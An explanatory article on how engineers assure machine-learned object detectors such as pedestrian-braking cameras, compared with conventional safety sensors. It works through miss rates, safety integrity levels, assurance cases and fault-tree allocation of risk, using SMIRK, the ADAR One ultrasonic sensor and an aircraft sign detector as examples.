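# Assuring machine-learned sensors: what tests can show about a learned detector compared with a conventional safety sensor

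## What is an ML-based sensor, and what does assuring one involve?

An ML-based sensor is a physical sensor, such as a camera, a radar or a lidar (a laser scanner), combined with a trained machine-learning model that uses its signal to detect and locate objects such as people and cars. Some cars already brake in response to such detections, and engineers are working on similar sensors for railways, aircraft and industrial machines. In a conventional safety sensor, an engineer designs the detection rule from known physics and explicit logic. For example, a light curtain guards a press with a row of light beams, and the press stops when a hand interrupts a beam. A trained camera's rule for recognising pedestrians instead comes from fitting a model to thousands of example images.

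Assuring a sensor means showing, with evidence that a sceptical outsider can check, that it is safe enough for a stated use. For a sensor that protects people, this depends mainly on how often it fails to report someone who is there. Engineers can largely work that out for a light curtain from the physics of the beam and the failure rates of its parts, but they mostly can't use this method for a trained model.

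### From the lens to the brakes

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents the whole design of SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system. SMIRK is several years old and has run only in a driving simulator, but every step is public, so a reader can follow a single image through it.

When the radar detects something ahead, ordinary code calculates the time to collision. If that is under four seconds, the code passes the latest camera image, 752 by 480 pixels, to the pedestrian detector, a neural network with about 7.5 million parameters (numbers set during training). The network outputs bounding boxes, which are rectangles around possible pedestrians, each with a confidence score between 0 and 1. Code discards boxes that score below a fixed threshold. If any box remains, a second network checks whether the image is too unlike the training images to trust, and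 hand-written rules check whether the detection is plausible, for example that the pedestrian is not in mid-air. If the detection passes these checks, the system brakes at full power.

Two of these steps, the pedestrian detector and the check for unfamiliar images, are learned, and programmers wrote the rest. The check for unfamiliar images is a runtime monitor, a separate check during operation for signs that the sensor should not be trusted. The detector matters most because no later step in SMIRK can recover a pedestrian the detector missed.

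Other systems arrange the chain slightly differently. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) describes a system that uses an aircraft's forward camera to detect No Entry signs during taxiing. Pre-processing turns the video into images, a learned detector examines each one, and a conventional confirmation step counts the detections among 12 images before it alerts the braking controller. In a fully automated car, the detections usually go into a "world model", a list of the objects around the vehicle. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) places the boundary for testing between the software that builds this list and the software that plans a path from it.

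Developers divide their example images into three sets. They use training data to set the model's parameters. They use validation data, which are kept out of the fitting process, to choose between versions and fix settings such as the threshold. They keep test data out of both steps, so that the final score comes from images that had no influence on the model. Neighbouring frames of a video are nearly identical, so putting them in different sets would undermine this separation. Borg and colleagues therefore kept all frames of a sequence together when they split the data between training and validation, and used different simulated people for development and testing. They also had engineers from another company, who had taken no part in building the model, run the last round of tests on a further 208,884 images.

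Once training stops, the model is fixed, and an identical image will always produce an identical output. It may seem odd, then, to speak of its failure *probability*. As Pai explains, the chance lies in the inputs:

P(failure) = Σ e(x) · P(x)

The sum runs over all possible inputs x. P(x) is how often x occurs in use, and e(x) is 1 if the model gets x wrong and 0 if it gets x right. Suppose a detector misses everyone who holds an umbrella low in front of them, and nobody else. If such people make up one encounter in 20,000, its miss rate is one in 20,000. In a rainier city where they make up one in 2,000, the same software has a miss rate ten times as high. A miss rate therefore depends on both the model and the operational profile, which is how often each kind of situation occurs in real use. Engineers call a design limit like this one, where nothing is broken, a functional insufficiency.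 Road vehicles have a separate standard, ISO 21448, for the hazards that such limits cause.

### Misses, false alarms and the threshold between them

An encounter is one occasion on which the sensor must report an object while there is still time to act safely. A dangerous miss is an encounter in which the report does not come in time. A false alarm is a report of an object that is not there. To count either, testers need ground truth, a record of what was present. They usually count a reported box as correct if the area it shares with the true box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover.

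Lowering the confidence threshold reduces the number of people the detector misses but increases false alarms. Suppose the box around a person in half shade scores 0.41 and the box around a traffic cone scores 0.43. SMIRK's threshold of 0.448 would discard both boxes, avoiding a false alarm but missing the person. A threshold of 0.40 would keep both, so the car would brake for the person but also for the cone. No threshold would keep the person and discard the cone, because the cone scored higher.

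A very low threshold would cause more false alarms, and braking hard for no reason can also kill. Borg and colleagues rated a missed pedestrian as the more severe hazard, but an attentive driver can still prevent it by braking, whereas the driver can do nothing about "ghost braking". They chose a threshold of 0.448 to satisfy a limit on false alarms, and accepted the misses that came with it.

Two ratios summarise the result: recall, the share of real objects that the sensor detects, and precision, the share of its detections that are real. The counts below are for pedestrians within 50 metres in SMIRK's independent test. They show the detector alone first, then the detector with the check for unfamiliar images switched on.

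| | People detected | People missed | Wrong boxes | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 86,847 | 165 | 178 | 99.81% | 99.80% |
| With unfamiliar-image check | 84,085 | 2,927 | 21 | 96.64% | 99.98% |

The check removed 157 wrong boxes and 2,762 correct ones, about 18 for each wrong box. It still met the project's requirement, which allowed the detector to miss up to 7% of pedestrians at that range. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) describes the same trade-off for a lidar detector. There the threshold applies to uncertainty, so a lower setting is stricter. When it rejects a correct detection, the motion planner never receives that car.

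Some of the "wrong" boxes in these counts sat on real people and were merely too large or too small, so braking for them would have been right. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes such misplaced boxes from "ghost detections", which have no pedestrian anywhere near them. Pedestrians are also easy to detect in simulated images. On a standard set of real street photographs, the detectors from 2018 to 2022 that the paper lists had miss rates of 8.7% to 11%, averaged over nine threshold settings.

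The counts are also per image, whereas an encounter with a pedestrian spans many images. How many depends on where the last safe braking point lies. Feifel and colleagues calculate this for a car at 30 km/h on a road with poor grip (a friction coefficient of 0.3). Braking takes 12 metres, and the car covers another 4 during 0.4 seconds of processing. They add 4 for the distance from the rear axle to the front of the car and 2 as a margin, for a total of 22 metres. At 50 km/h the same formula gives 45 metres. At 30 km/h, a car that takes ten images a second, as SMIRK does, collects about 33 between 50 metres and 22 metres from a pedestrian. Missing the pedestrian in one of these images hardly matters, but missing them in all 33 is a dangerous miss. This is more likely than it would be if the misses were independent, because whatever hid the pedestrian in the first image is often still there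 in the next.

A car can hit a pedestrian who starts late even if the sensor misses nothing. This happened in two of SMIRK's 25 simulated pedestrian scenarios, where the pedestrians started only 15 and 20 metres ahead and the detector responded in the first possible image.

For example, a forward camera on a vehicle might have to report a person in the vehicle's path before the last safe braking point, and miss at most one encounter in 10,000. This figure is illustrative, not taken from a standard. A real one would have to follow from a safety target for the whole vehicle.

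### Per demand or per hour

Safety engineers express failure in two ways, and it is easy to confuse them. The probability of failure on demand is the chance that a safety function fails when something calls on it. The failure rate per hour is how often dangerous failures occur as time passes. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, uses both to define four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026) sets out the ranges:

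| Level | Low demand: probability of dangerous failure per demand | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

Each range includes its lower limit and excludes its upper one. "Low demand" means the safety function is needed at most once a year. Intertek's example is a household smoke alarm, which senses all the time but may never be exposed to a fire. The right-hand column covers functions that are needed more often, or that keep a machine safe as part of its normal running.

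These ranges come from the standard's 2010 second edition, which still applies. Voting on the first part of a third edition closed on 13 November 2026, according to Genorma's catalogue entry *IEC 61508-1 ED3*. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

The demand rate links the two measures. When a safety function is the only protection, the number of hazardous events per hour equals the number of demands per hour multiplied by the probability of failure per demand. *How to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs) classified as high-demand mode* (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025) gives the example of a pressure-relief system on a process plant. With two demands a year, the system is allowed to fail five times in 1,000 demands, which is SIL 2. With 20 demands a year, keeping the overall risk the same means allowing only five failures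 in 10,000 demands, which is SIL 3.

It is easy to make this mistake with the example camera. Its miss rate of one in 10,000 encounters, or 10⁻⁴, is at the strict end of SIL 3 in the left-hand column. But that column is for functions that face a demand once a year or less, and a car in a town may meet people in its path every day. At one encounter an hour, the camera would produce 10⁻⁴ dangerous misses per hour, ten times the upper limit of SIL 1. Whether that rate is tolerable depends on what else could prevent an injury after a miss, such as a driver or a second sensor.

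### Claim, argument, evidence

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote a set of templates for such cases, including one for an ML-based sensor within a larger autonomous system. In their scheme, a claim asserts a property of the system, and the argument is the reasoning that connects the claim to factual evidence. They treat a claim without a justification as an assumption.

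"The vehicle is adequately safe" is too vague to test, so the writer of the case breaks it down into more specific claims. For the example camera, one of these would be that it misses at most one encounter in 10,000 within its operating domain, meaning the places, weather, light and traffic in which the system is allowed to operate. The evidence might be a log of test encounters, scored against ground truth. The writer then has to explain why a log of past encounters supports a claim about future ones. That explanation depends on further claims that the mix of test situations matches the operational profile, that the ground truth is right, and that the vehicle carries the same model that the testers examined.

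Bloomfield and colleagues also ask the writer to look for "defeaters", reasons why a claim might not hold. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as records of the detector repeatedly missing people in wheelchairs. An undercutting defeater only removes the grounds for believing the claim. For example, if nobody tested the camera at dusk, the claim may still be true at dusk, but the log is no evidence that it is. Trained detectors are especially open to undercutting defeaters because they have no written detection rule from which an engineer could work out how they behave in untested conditions.

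Assuring even a small system takes a lot of documentation. SMIRK's operating domain is a rural road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and never more than one pedestrian. The method that Borg and colleagues followed still required 34 separate documents, data sets and test results for the one learned component.

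## What evidence supports a conventional safety sensor, and why does it not carry over?

In June 2026 exida, a company that assesses safety equipment, certified the ADAR One, an ultrasonic sensor made by the Norwegian company Sonair. It stops a robot or other machine when someone comes too close. Although the product is new, it counts as a conventional safety sensor because its detection rule comes from the physics of sound. It is supported by most of the usual kinds of evidence, which makes it a useful comparison for the example camera.

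According to Sonair's *ADAR One user manual*, the device emits 13 to 18 pulses of ultrasound a second and picks up the echoes with an array of receivers. It calculates an object's distance from the time an echo takes to return, and its direction from small differences in arrival time between the receivers. Software turns the echoes into points in space and compares them with a protective zone that the machine's designer has set in advance. If a strong enough echo comes from inside the zone, the device switches off its safety outputs and the machine stops.

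The rule is the same for a person and a pallet, so the device never has to tell them apart. That is acceptable in a zone that should be empty, but a car in a town can't stop for every object near it. ADAR One's range is also short: it detects a torso up to 3 metres away, whereas the car in Feifel and colleagues' calculation needs 22 metres at 30 km/h. A forward camera has a harder task, and developers use learned models for it because nobody has found a simple physical rule that works.

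### Part failures and self-diagnosis

Engineers use a failure modes, effects and diagnostic analysis to estimate for assessors how often the hardware will fail. They list the ways each part of the circuit can fail, such as a short circuit or a slow drift. For each failure, they estimate a rate, work out its effect on the sensor's output, and check whether the sensor's self-diagnosis would detect it. The rates come from experience with similar equipment. SINTEF's *PDS Data Handbook* (2021), for example, gives failure rates for industrial sensors based on operating records.

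exida's *EC Type-Examination Certificate* (2026) gives the totals for ADAR One:

| Effect of the hardware failure | Failures per billion hours |
|---|---|
| Puts nobody in danger | 394 |
| Dangerous, but self-diagnosis catches it | 2,801 |
| Dangerous, and self-diagnosis does not catch it | 150 |
| Total | 3,345 |

Self-diagnosis detects 2,801 of the 2,951 dangerous failures per billion hours, or 95%. The device then switches off at least one of its two safety outputs within a second. The other 150 amount to 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, which is within the SIL 2 range. If 1,000 of these sensors ran continuously for their full 20-year life, about 26 would develop a dangerous fault that self-diagnosis didn't detect.

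This evidence carries over to a learned camera. Engineers can analyse its image chip, processor and memory in the same way, and the camera can check automatically that its stored parameters haven't changed. But the analysis covers only hardware, as Emerson states in the summary of its analysis of a vibrating-fork sensor that detects the liquid level in a tank.

For a learned camera, hardware may be a small part of the problem. At one encounter an hour, the example camera's permitted misses come to 10⁻⁴ per hour, nearly 700 times ADAR One's rate of undetected dangerous failures. (The comparison is rough, because a camera with a hidden fault could miss everyone until somebody found it.)

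### Failing with nothing broken

A random hardware fault begins at some moment, in a part that worked until then. Engineers can therefore give such faults a rate per hour, and self-diagnosis can catch them by comparing the device's state with a known good one.

A functional insufficiency, such as a detector's failure to recognize people behind low umbrellas, is already present when the detector leaves the factory. The detector's memory is intact and its calculations are correct, so a self-check finds nothing wrong. A spare camera running the same model would probably miss the same person.

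ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard for these hazards, covers both gaps in the specification and limits of performance. A specification has a gap if, for example, nobody thought to require detection of people lying on the road. An example of a performance limit is a camera whose images have too little contrast at dusk for the detection that the specification requires.

Ordinary software bugs, which safety engineers call systematic faults, are also there from the start. But a bug is a departure from what the programmer intended, and a careful reader of the code can find it. Training can leave a blind spot even when nobody has made a mistake. Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, argue that learned components cannot directly meet functional safety standards because their outputs can be wrong even when developers have followed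 a reliable process perfectly. Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), writing about driverless freight trains in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, point out that safety depends on the choice of training and validation data as well as on the software.

Conventional sensors have functional insufficiencies too. ADAR One may fail to detect a person in a fur coat, because fur absorbs ultrasound, and sharp corners and thin edges return weak echoes. Because these cases are predictable from acoustics, Sonair can list them in a manual and tell customers to run their own tests if fur coats are likely on site. The developer of a learned detector has no comparable theory of which people the detector will miss.

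### Test objects and the meaning of "person"

A sensor can fail to detect people even when its hardware has no faults, so protective devices for machinery also have to meet the requirements of IEC 61496, which sorts devices into types. SICK's *Changes to IEC 61496 and their consequences for using electro-sensitive protective devices* (2015) explains that a device has to meet the requirements for its type as well as those for its SIL. ADAR One is a Type 3 device, the type that goes with SIL 2.

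Testers check detection with standard objects. For ADAR One, a cylinder 70 mm across, covered in two layers of corduroy, represents the lower leg of anyone over 14 in ordinary clothes. The device has to detect this cylinder up to 2.5 metres away, at angles of up to 60 degrees from straight ahead. A 155 mm cylinder, also covered in corduroy, represents a torso, and a hard 30 mm cylinder represents a hazardous object.

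One cylinder can represent millions of legs because echo strength follows simple rules. A thick cylinder returns a stronger echo than a thin one of the same material, so if the device detects a 70 mm leg in corduroy, it should also detect a 90 mm leg in corduroy at the same place. Software testers call such a group of cases an equivalence class, and they test the hardest cases at its boundary to cover the rest.

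Sonair still had to work out which test objects suited its ultrasonic sensor, because IEC 61496 was designed around light curtains and laser scanners and its test pieces are meant for light. Sonair's chief executive, Knut Sandven, told Wessling (2026), in *Sonair ADAR One 3D ultrasonic sensor is now safety-certified*, that the company had to restate the tests in terms of how strongly an object reflects sound. It could do this because it knew which physical property mattered for detection.

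Testers can't be sure that a learned detector will give the same result in similar cases. Suppose the example camera detects a man in a dark coat 40 metres away. It will probably also detect him at 35 metres or with a rucksack on, but it could miss him if he is now in front of a dark doorway, or if the rucksack gives him an outline that was rare in training. That uncertainty is too great for a camera that is allowed to miss only one encounter in 10,000. Morikawa and Matsubara conclude that testing by equivalence classes and boundary values cannot be applied to learned software.

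Public benchmarks don't solve this either. Every developer can use the same images, as with a standard test object, but a good score on them doesn't imply a good score elsewhere. Bloomfield and colleagues think results on generic data sets are useful for showing that a model is fast enough and of good general quality, but are unlikely to support a claim about how well a sensor detects things in a particular application.

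The testing problem stems from the requirement itself. "Detect anything that reflects at least as much sound as this cylinder" is a complete specification, because an engineer can measure any object and decide whether it qualifies. A requirement to detect any person is incomplete. It should presumably cover someone carrying a mattress, a child whose feet are all that shows below a car door, and a man asleep under a blanket. People can recognise these cases on sight, but nobody can write down in advance which patterns of pixels they will produce.

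Public places make the list longer. A sensor there may also have to detect wheelchairs, walking sticks and infusion stands, according to a draft standard for safety sensors that iTeh's *Varnost strojev* (2026) reproduces in part. (The title is Slovenian for "safety of machinery".)

Developers use a collection of labelled images in place of the missing specification, but the collection has gaps and no record of them. If nobody in 100,000 training images is carrying a mattress, a developer will notice the gap only if they think to check for mattresses. Testers have the same difficulty, because even when they have tested every requirement on a list, they can't show that the list covers every way a person can look.

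### Weather, dirt and IEC TS 62998

ADAR One's detection figures apply between 0 and 50°C, at 10% to 95% humidity, at altitudes up to 2,300 metres, and for objects moving at up to 5 metres per second relative to the sensor. Outside these limits, the sensor may detect less well, and Sonair does not guarantee its performance.

General standards such as IEC 61508 give designers little help in setting and testing limits like these. According to the introduction to the 2026 draft standard, in iTeh's preview, they lack sufficient guidance on detecting objects under certain environmental conditions, which can lead to "an intolerable risk to persons". A 2019 technical specification, IEC TS 62998-1, was the first attempt to provide this guidance for sensors of all kinds. According to IEC (2019), it covers environmental influences, and tests for them, both indoors and outdoors. The 2026 draft, on which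 voting closed on 1 May 2026, would replace it with a full international standard.

The specification treats environmental effects on a sensor much as other standards treat broken parts. The manufacturer states the conditions in which the sensor should work. Losing the ability to detect within those conditions counts as a failure to danger, even when every part is intact. The specification limits how often the environment may cause such failures, and the limits depend on the sensor's performance class, from A to F. Class D corresponds to SIL 2, according to Controls, Drives & Automation's *Certifiable sensor safety outdoors*.

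A related requirement concerns the sensor's output. Suppose a sensor faces D demands an hour, and its output is safe with probability P each time. Dangerous outputs then occur D × (1 − P) times an hour. To keep this below a limit L, the sensor needs

P > 1 − L/D

For SIL 2, L is 10⁻⁶ per hour. With four demands an hour, the rate that Sonair specifies for ADAR One, L/D is 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, or one dangerous output in four million. This matches the specification's value for class D. Morikawa and Matsubara reproduce the values for all six classes:

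| Performance class | Permitted share of dangerous outputs | Equivalent to one in |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.4 × 10⁻³ | about 420 |
| B | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 |
| C | 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ | about 330,000 |
| D | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 4 million |
| E | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 40 million |
| F | 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 400 million |

The example camera, at one miss in 10,000, would only reach class A.

Morikawa and Matsubara suggest using this method for learned components, because their outputs also vary with the environment. Their example is a distance measurement. Suppose the readings scatter around the true distance in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 cm. The system then has to tolerate errors of about five standard deviations, or 10 cm, for all but one reading in four million to be acceptable. A designer can allow for this by making the protective zone 10 cm larger. Designers following Sonair's manual also extend the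 zone by set safety supplements.

A margin like this helps when a learned detector puts a box slightly in the wrong place, but not when it produces no box at all. There is also no reason to expect misses to follow a bell curve, so engineers can't calculate the rare error from the typical one. They have to estimate P by counting misses, which takes a great many encounters at the rates in the table.

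The outdoorScan3, from the German company SICK, is the first safety laser scanner certified for outdoor use, and it shows how the method works when the physics is simple. PresseBox's *New test basis for outdoor applications* reports that the testing company TÜV Rheinland certified it under IEC TS 62998. SICK specifies that the scanner can detect surfaces that reflect as little as 1.8% of the light, and that its cover can be up to 30% dirty before detection suffers, if the dirt is even. SICK's *How the outdoorScan3 handles rain* describes it as reliable in moderate rain of up to 10 mm an hour.

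Weather affects a laser scanner mostly by changing how much light returns to it and from where. The result is often a false alarm, which is a nuisance but safe. SICK warns that rain, fog, leaves or insects in the protective field can make the scanner stop the machine when nobody is there.

Weather affects a camera image in many more ways. Fog lowers the contrast, a low sun casts long shadows, a wet road reflects headlights, and people put up umbrellas. Any of these could cause a false alarm or a miss. Testers can still put a camera with a learned detector in a climate chamber, spray it with water and shake it, but passing these tests only shows that the camera produces a clear image in those conditions, not that the model will detect a person in that image.

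IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2023), Part 3 of IEC TS 62998, gives guidance on sensor algorithms, with one flowchart for algorithms based on requirements and another for those based on training data. Sonair's *EU Declaration of Conformity* lists both parts among the standards for ADAR One, but exida's certificate names neither.

### Repeat tests and service records

Some evidence becomes available only after installation, through proof tests, which Pepperl+Fuchs defines as periodic checks for hidden faults. These tests matter most for sensors that can go years without a demand, because nothing else would reveal that they had stopped working. The safety manual *U2 Combination Viewing Head and Signal Processors* sets a five-year proof test interval for a SIL 3 flame sensor.

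If hidden faults arise at a constant rate λ and technicians test the sensor every T hours, a fault goes unnoticed for T/2 hours on average, so the sensor is out of action for a fraction of about λT/2 of the time. At ADAR One's rate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, that would be 0.33% with a test every five years and 0.07% with a test every year.

Proof tests work because faults build up over time and a repair removes them. In a camera with a learned detector, they can reveal a scratched lens or a failing image chip. But the model's blind spots are there from the start, so repeating a test with the same images reveals nothing new. A technician who walks in front of the camera once a year and sees it respond has shown that it still works, but has learned almost nothing about whether it misses one encounter in 10,000.

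Years of use without trouble can also count as evidence, which engineers call "proven in use". According to Morikawa and Matsubara, the software and processor chip must be identical to those in the earlier use, and IEC 61508 requires a record of at least a year. IEC TS 62998 does not include this kind of evidence. ADAR One didn't need it for its hardware rating, because exida used a route through IEC 61508 that relies on analysing faults and self-diagnosis.

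A learned camera could in principle build up such a record, as long as nobody retrained it, but the record would be harder to apply elsewhere. A leg reflects ultrasound in much the same way in Oslo and Singapore, whereas clothes, streets and light differ, so a year of good performance in one city is weak evidence of how the camera will perform in another.

### Development process and code review

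For design errors, ADAR One's certificate gives a "systematic capability" of 2 rather than a failure rate. This means that Sonair's design process met the SIL 2 requirements, which exida says are meant to protect sufficiently against such errors. Sandven told Wessling that the rigour of this process, more than the hardware figures, "actually earns the certificate", and that the documents ran to many thousands of pages.

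Engineers developing a conventional safety sensor write down what its software must do, divide that into smaller requirements, and write code for each one. Reviewers check that the code matches the requirements, and testers run at least one test for each requirement. This process gives good evidence of safety if most dangerous behaviour comes from human mistakes, because someone has a chance to catch a mistake at every step.

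The same process works for much of a learned camera. Engineers can review the code that reads the image, runs the network and applies the threshold. Bloomfield and colleagues cite examples of static analysis, which checks code without running it, and of formal methods on machine-learning libraries. Developers can also keep records of where the images came from, who labelled them and which version of the model they trained. These measures protect against errors such as a program that swaps two colour channels, but they don't show how many people a correctly built model will miss.

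Code review cannot establish what a learned model will detect. A reviewer can read a light curtain's rule, "if a beam is blocked, stop the press", and know what it will do for any hand. SMIRK's pedestrian detector has millions of parameters instead of such a rule. A reviewer could confirm that the software multiplies them correctly and still not know whether it will detect a man with an umbrella. If it misses him, no line of code is wrong, and no single parameter is likely to be the cause. Developers can retrain the model on more images of people with umbrellas, but this may change its response to other images, so Morikawa and Matsubara conclude that developers must validate the whole system again.

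Morikawa and Matsubara also examined whether four tools for explaining learned models could replace review. LIME, which explains individual outputs, could partly support review of the model's inner workings. CORELS, which produces a list of if-then rules, could partly help with specification, consistency checks and review. Two methods that pick out representative examples could partly help with specification and consistency checks. None did any of these jobs fully. The assessment dates from 2020, but later tools would face the same basic difficulty, because even a perfect explanation of why a model detected one person does not establish what it will do with the next.

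### How the Adelard template divides the argument

In 2021, Bloomfield and colleagues at the consultancy Adelard wrote a template for Britain's defence laboratory. The template deals with this mixture by splitting the sensor's assurance case into two parts. The conventional part covers requirements including electrical ones, temperature, humidity and what the sensor does when its hardware fails. Type tests and bench tests can support these claims, as they do for ADAR One.

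The learned part has to show that the model meets its requirements for recognising objects. It has two branches:

- **Development.** The writer argues that the algorithm suits the task, that the software tools are trustworthy, that the data are adequate, and that competent people followed a suitable training process. Adequate data means enough images, with enough variety, that someone has checked and that contain the features that matter.
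- **Trials.** The writer argues from the sensor's measured performance, in simulation and in the real world.

A further claim has to explain how the evidence from development and trials combines. Good development should give a reader some initial confidence in the sensor, which the trials then raise or lower. Bloomfield and colleagues call this claim "extremely important and technically challenging". It is difficult because the development evidence has to be turned into a number. For hardware, engineers can use decades of failure records to do this. For a learned sensor, most engineers would agree that careful labelling and varied images make a low miss rate more likely, but there is no accepted way to estimate how much more likely.

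The template lists possible defeaters for the learned part, with remedies. Many of the remedies are practical. For example, if trials omit critical situations, testers can recreate known incidents. But one defeater is the lack of validated models to connect test results to the sensor's reliability, and the remedies listed for it are "more sophisticated models" and further research. Another is that the usual performance measures may not measure safety properly.

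In one of its examples, a detector called YOLOv3 had found 87% of traffic lights in a test. To use this figure, the writer of a safety case would need to claim that the traffic lights in the test represent those on the road, and that adapting the general-purpose model to this task hadn't made it worse. Even then, the 87% would be a figure per image, not per encounter with a traffic light.

The split is useful mainly because it keeps strong evidence for one claim from hiding weak evidence for another. In the template, none of the hardware evidence counts towards the claim that a learned camera detects people. Without the split, a reader might see excellent hardware, a thorough process and documentation as extensive as Sonair's, and take them together as proof of that claim.

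### Is the difference only one of degree?

Conventional software is often far too complex to prove correct. The Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines of code, and engineers in the ELISA project are working on how to use it in safety systems. Nobody expects them to show that it has no bugs. Even the much smaller program in ADAR One has a rating for its development process but no failure rate. If assessors accept conventional software without a failure rate, it may seem unfair to demand a measured miss rate from a learned detector.

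Morikawa and Matsubara reply that reviewers could in theory assure Linux by examining its code, because its behaviour follows from explicit design, whereas a learned model generalises from examples. In practice, nobody will ever follow every path through Linux. Its engineers have to rely on sampling, testing and trust in the process, as the developers of a learned detector do, so the objection is right that conventional assurance has never amounted to proof.

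But Linux and a learned detector differ in more than size. When Linux fails, an engineer can usually trace the failure to particular lines, say which requirement they break, and work out what else depends on them. The engineer can then search similar code for the same mistake. Developers learn much less from a missed pedestrian. They can guess that the pedestrian's umbrella was to blame and test more people with umbrellas, but they can't look up which other people the model will miss for the same reason.

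Part of the difficulty also comes from the task, and would remain without any learning. Suppose programmers wrote a pedestrian detector by hand, with a million rules about heads, legs and shadows. Reviewers could read the rules, but "person" would still have no complete specification, and nobody could be sure that the rules covered everyone. By contrast, a small learned network would be fairly easy to assure if it decided whether to stop a machine using only two numbers, the strength of an echo and its distance. Engineers could specify the right answer for every pair of numbers and check the network on a fine grid.

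The example camera is hard to assure because its task is open-ended and it follows a rule that nobody can read. Assessors of conventional sensors have some experience of each problem separately. They accept ultrasonic sensors that may miss fur coats, and can use physics to predict where the misses will be. They also accept software too long to check line by line, and have a written requirement that defines what counts as an error. For the camera, they have neither a physical basis for predicting misses nor a written definition of an error, so they need direct evidence of how often it misses people.

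## How does a system safety target become a miss rate for the detector?

A safety target normally applies to a whole vehicle or aircraft. To turn it into a limit on one detector's miss rate, engineers must decide how much of the permitted risk to allot to the detector, estimate how often it will need to detect a hazard, and identify what else could prevent an accident after a miss.

For the example camera, the calculation might go as follows. Suppose a manufacturer will accept one collision with an undetected person in 10 million hours of driving, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. The car has one encounter an hour, and when the camera misses someone, the driver still brakes in time on 999 occasions out of 1,000. The camera's permitted miss rate is then

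10⁻⁷ ÷ (1 × 0.001) = 10⁻⁴

or one encounter in 10,000. These inputs are only illustrative, and the result is very sensitive to them. If drivers come to rely on the camera and brake in time on only nine occasions out of ten, the permitted rate drops to one in a million. The calculation also assumes that whatever hides a person from the camera doesn't hide them from the driver.

### Dividing the risk with a fault tree

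Real systems have more parts, and engineers keep track of them with a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from an unwanted event to the failures that could cause it. If any one of several failures would cause the event, engineers add their probabilities, which is very nearly exact when the probabilities are small. If several failures have to happen together, engineers multiply the probabilities, provided the failures are independent.

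Pai applies this method to the No Entry sign detector. The unwanted event is a malfunction of the alert that warns pilots when they taxi towards a restricted area. Pai rates this as "minor" because the pilots should see the sign themselves, with the alert as extra protection. Aviation guidance allows minor failures once in 1,000 flight hours. Pai leaves out the system's automatic braking function. If an aircraft relied on it, a missed sign would probably count as more severe and the permitted rate would be lower.

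The alert can malfunction if the cockpit warning system fails, the braking controller fails, or the sign detector gives the controller a wrong result. An earlier version of the tree equated a missing alert with a loss of the alert function. Pai separates the two because an alert can fail to appear while every part of the system is switched on and working.

Pai also departs from normal aviation practice by giving the learned detector's misses a probability in the tree, based on the operational profile. Normally, only hardware failures get a probability, and developers rely on a rigorous process to prevent software errors.

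The tree allows missed signs to prevent the alert on 4 flights in 10,000. An average flight passes two No Entry signs, so Pai halves this to 2 in 10,000 per taxi operation, or one missed sign in 5,000. That is twice the rate permitted for the example camera.

### Six detections out of twelve

The detector examines one image at a time, so its developers need a maximum miss rate per image. To calculate it, they first need to know how many images the system gets. The aircraft in the example taxis at up to 30 knots, or 15.4 metres per second, and has to detect a sign from at most 85 metres away. A pilot who takes three seconds to react covers 46 metres in that time, and braking at 6 metres per second squared takes another 20 metres. That leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for collecting images.

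The system uses 12 images and confirms a sign if the detector finds it in at least six of them. It therefore misses the sign if the detector fails in seven or more. If the detector misses the sign in each image with probability p, and the images are independent, then

P(missed sign) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which i images fail. With p at 10%, the result depends heavily on how many detections the system requires:

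| Detections required out of 12 | Chance of missing the sign | Equivalent to one in |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ | about 290,000 |
| 6 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | about 20,000 |
| 7 | 5.4 × 10⁻⁴ | about 1,800 |

Pai chooses six detections and a per-image miss rate of at most 10%. This leaves some margin, because the detector could miss 12.4% of images before the system reached its limit of one missed sign in 5,000. Requiring only five detections would make missed signs much rarer, but false detections could then trigger an alert more easily. Pai has not yet included false detections in the method, and describes the current requirements as "more optimistic than they should be" for that reason.

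The formula implies that a detector that misses one image in ten will miss only one sign in 20,000. This rate is surprisingly low because the formula treats the 12 images as independent trials, like coin tosses, even though they all show the same sign within about a second.

Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent, but argues that the requirements are still valid because the formula only sets them, and developers must then test the system on real image sequences. This argument is good for the limit on missed signs, which developers can test directly, but weak for the per-image limit. A detector could meet the per-image limit of 10% and still miss signs 500 times as often as the fault tree allows. This would happen if it missed one sign in ten in all 12 images, perhaps because those signs had faded, and detected the rest in every image.

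### Misses that persist

The same thing can happen with the example camera. Suppose it gets five images of each person before the last safe braking point, needs to detect the person in only one, and misses people in 10% of images. If the misses were independent, it would miss 0.1⁵ of people, or one in 100,000, which is a tenth of the allowed rate.

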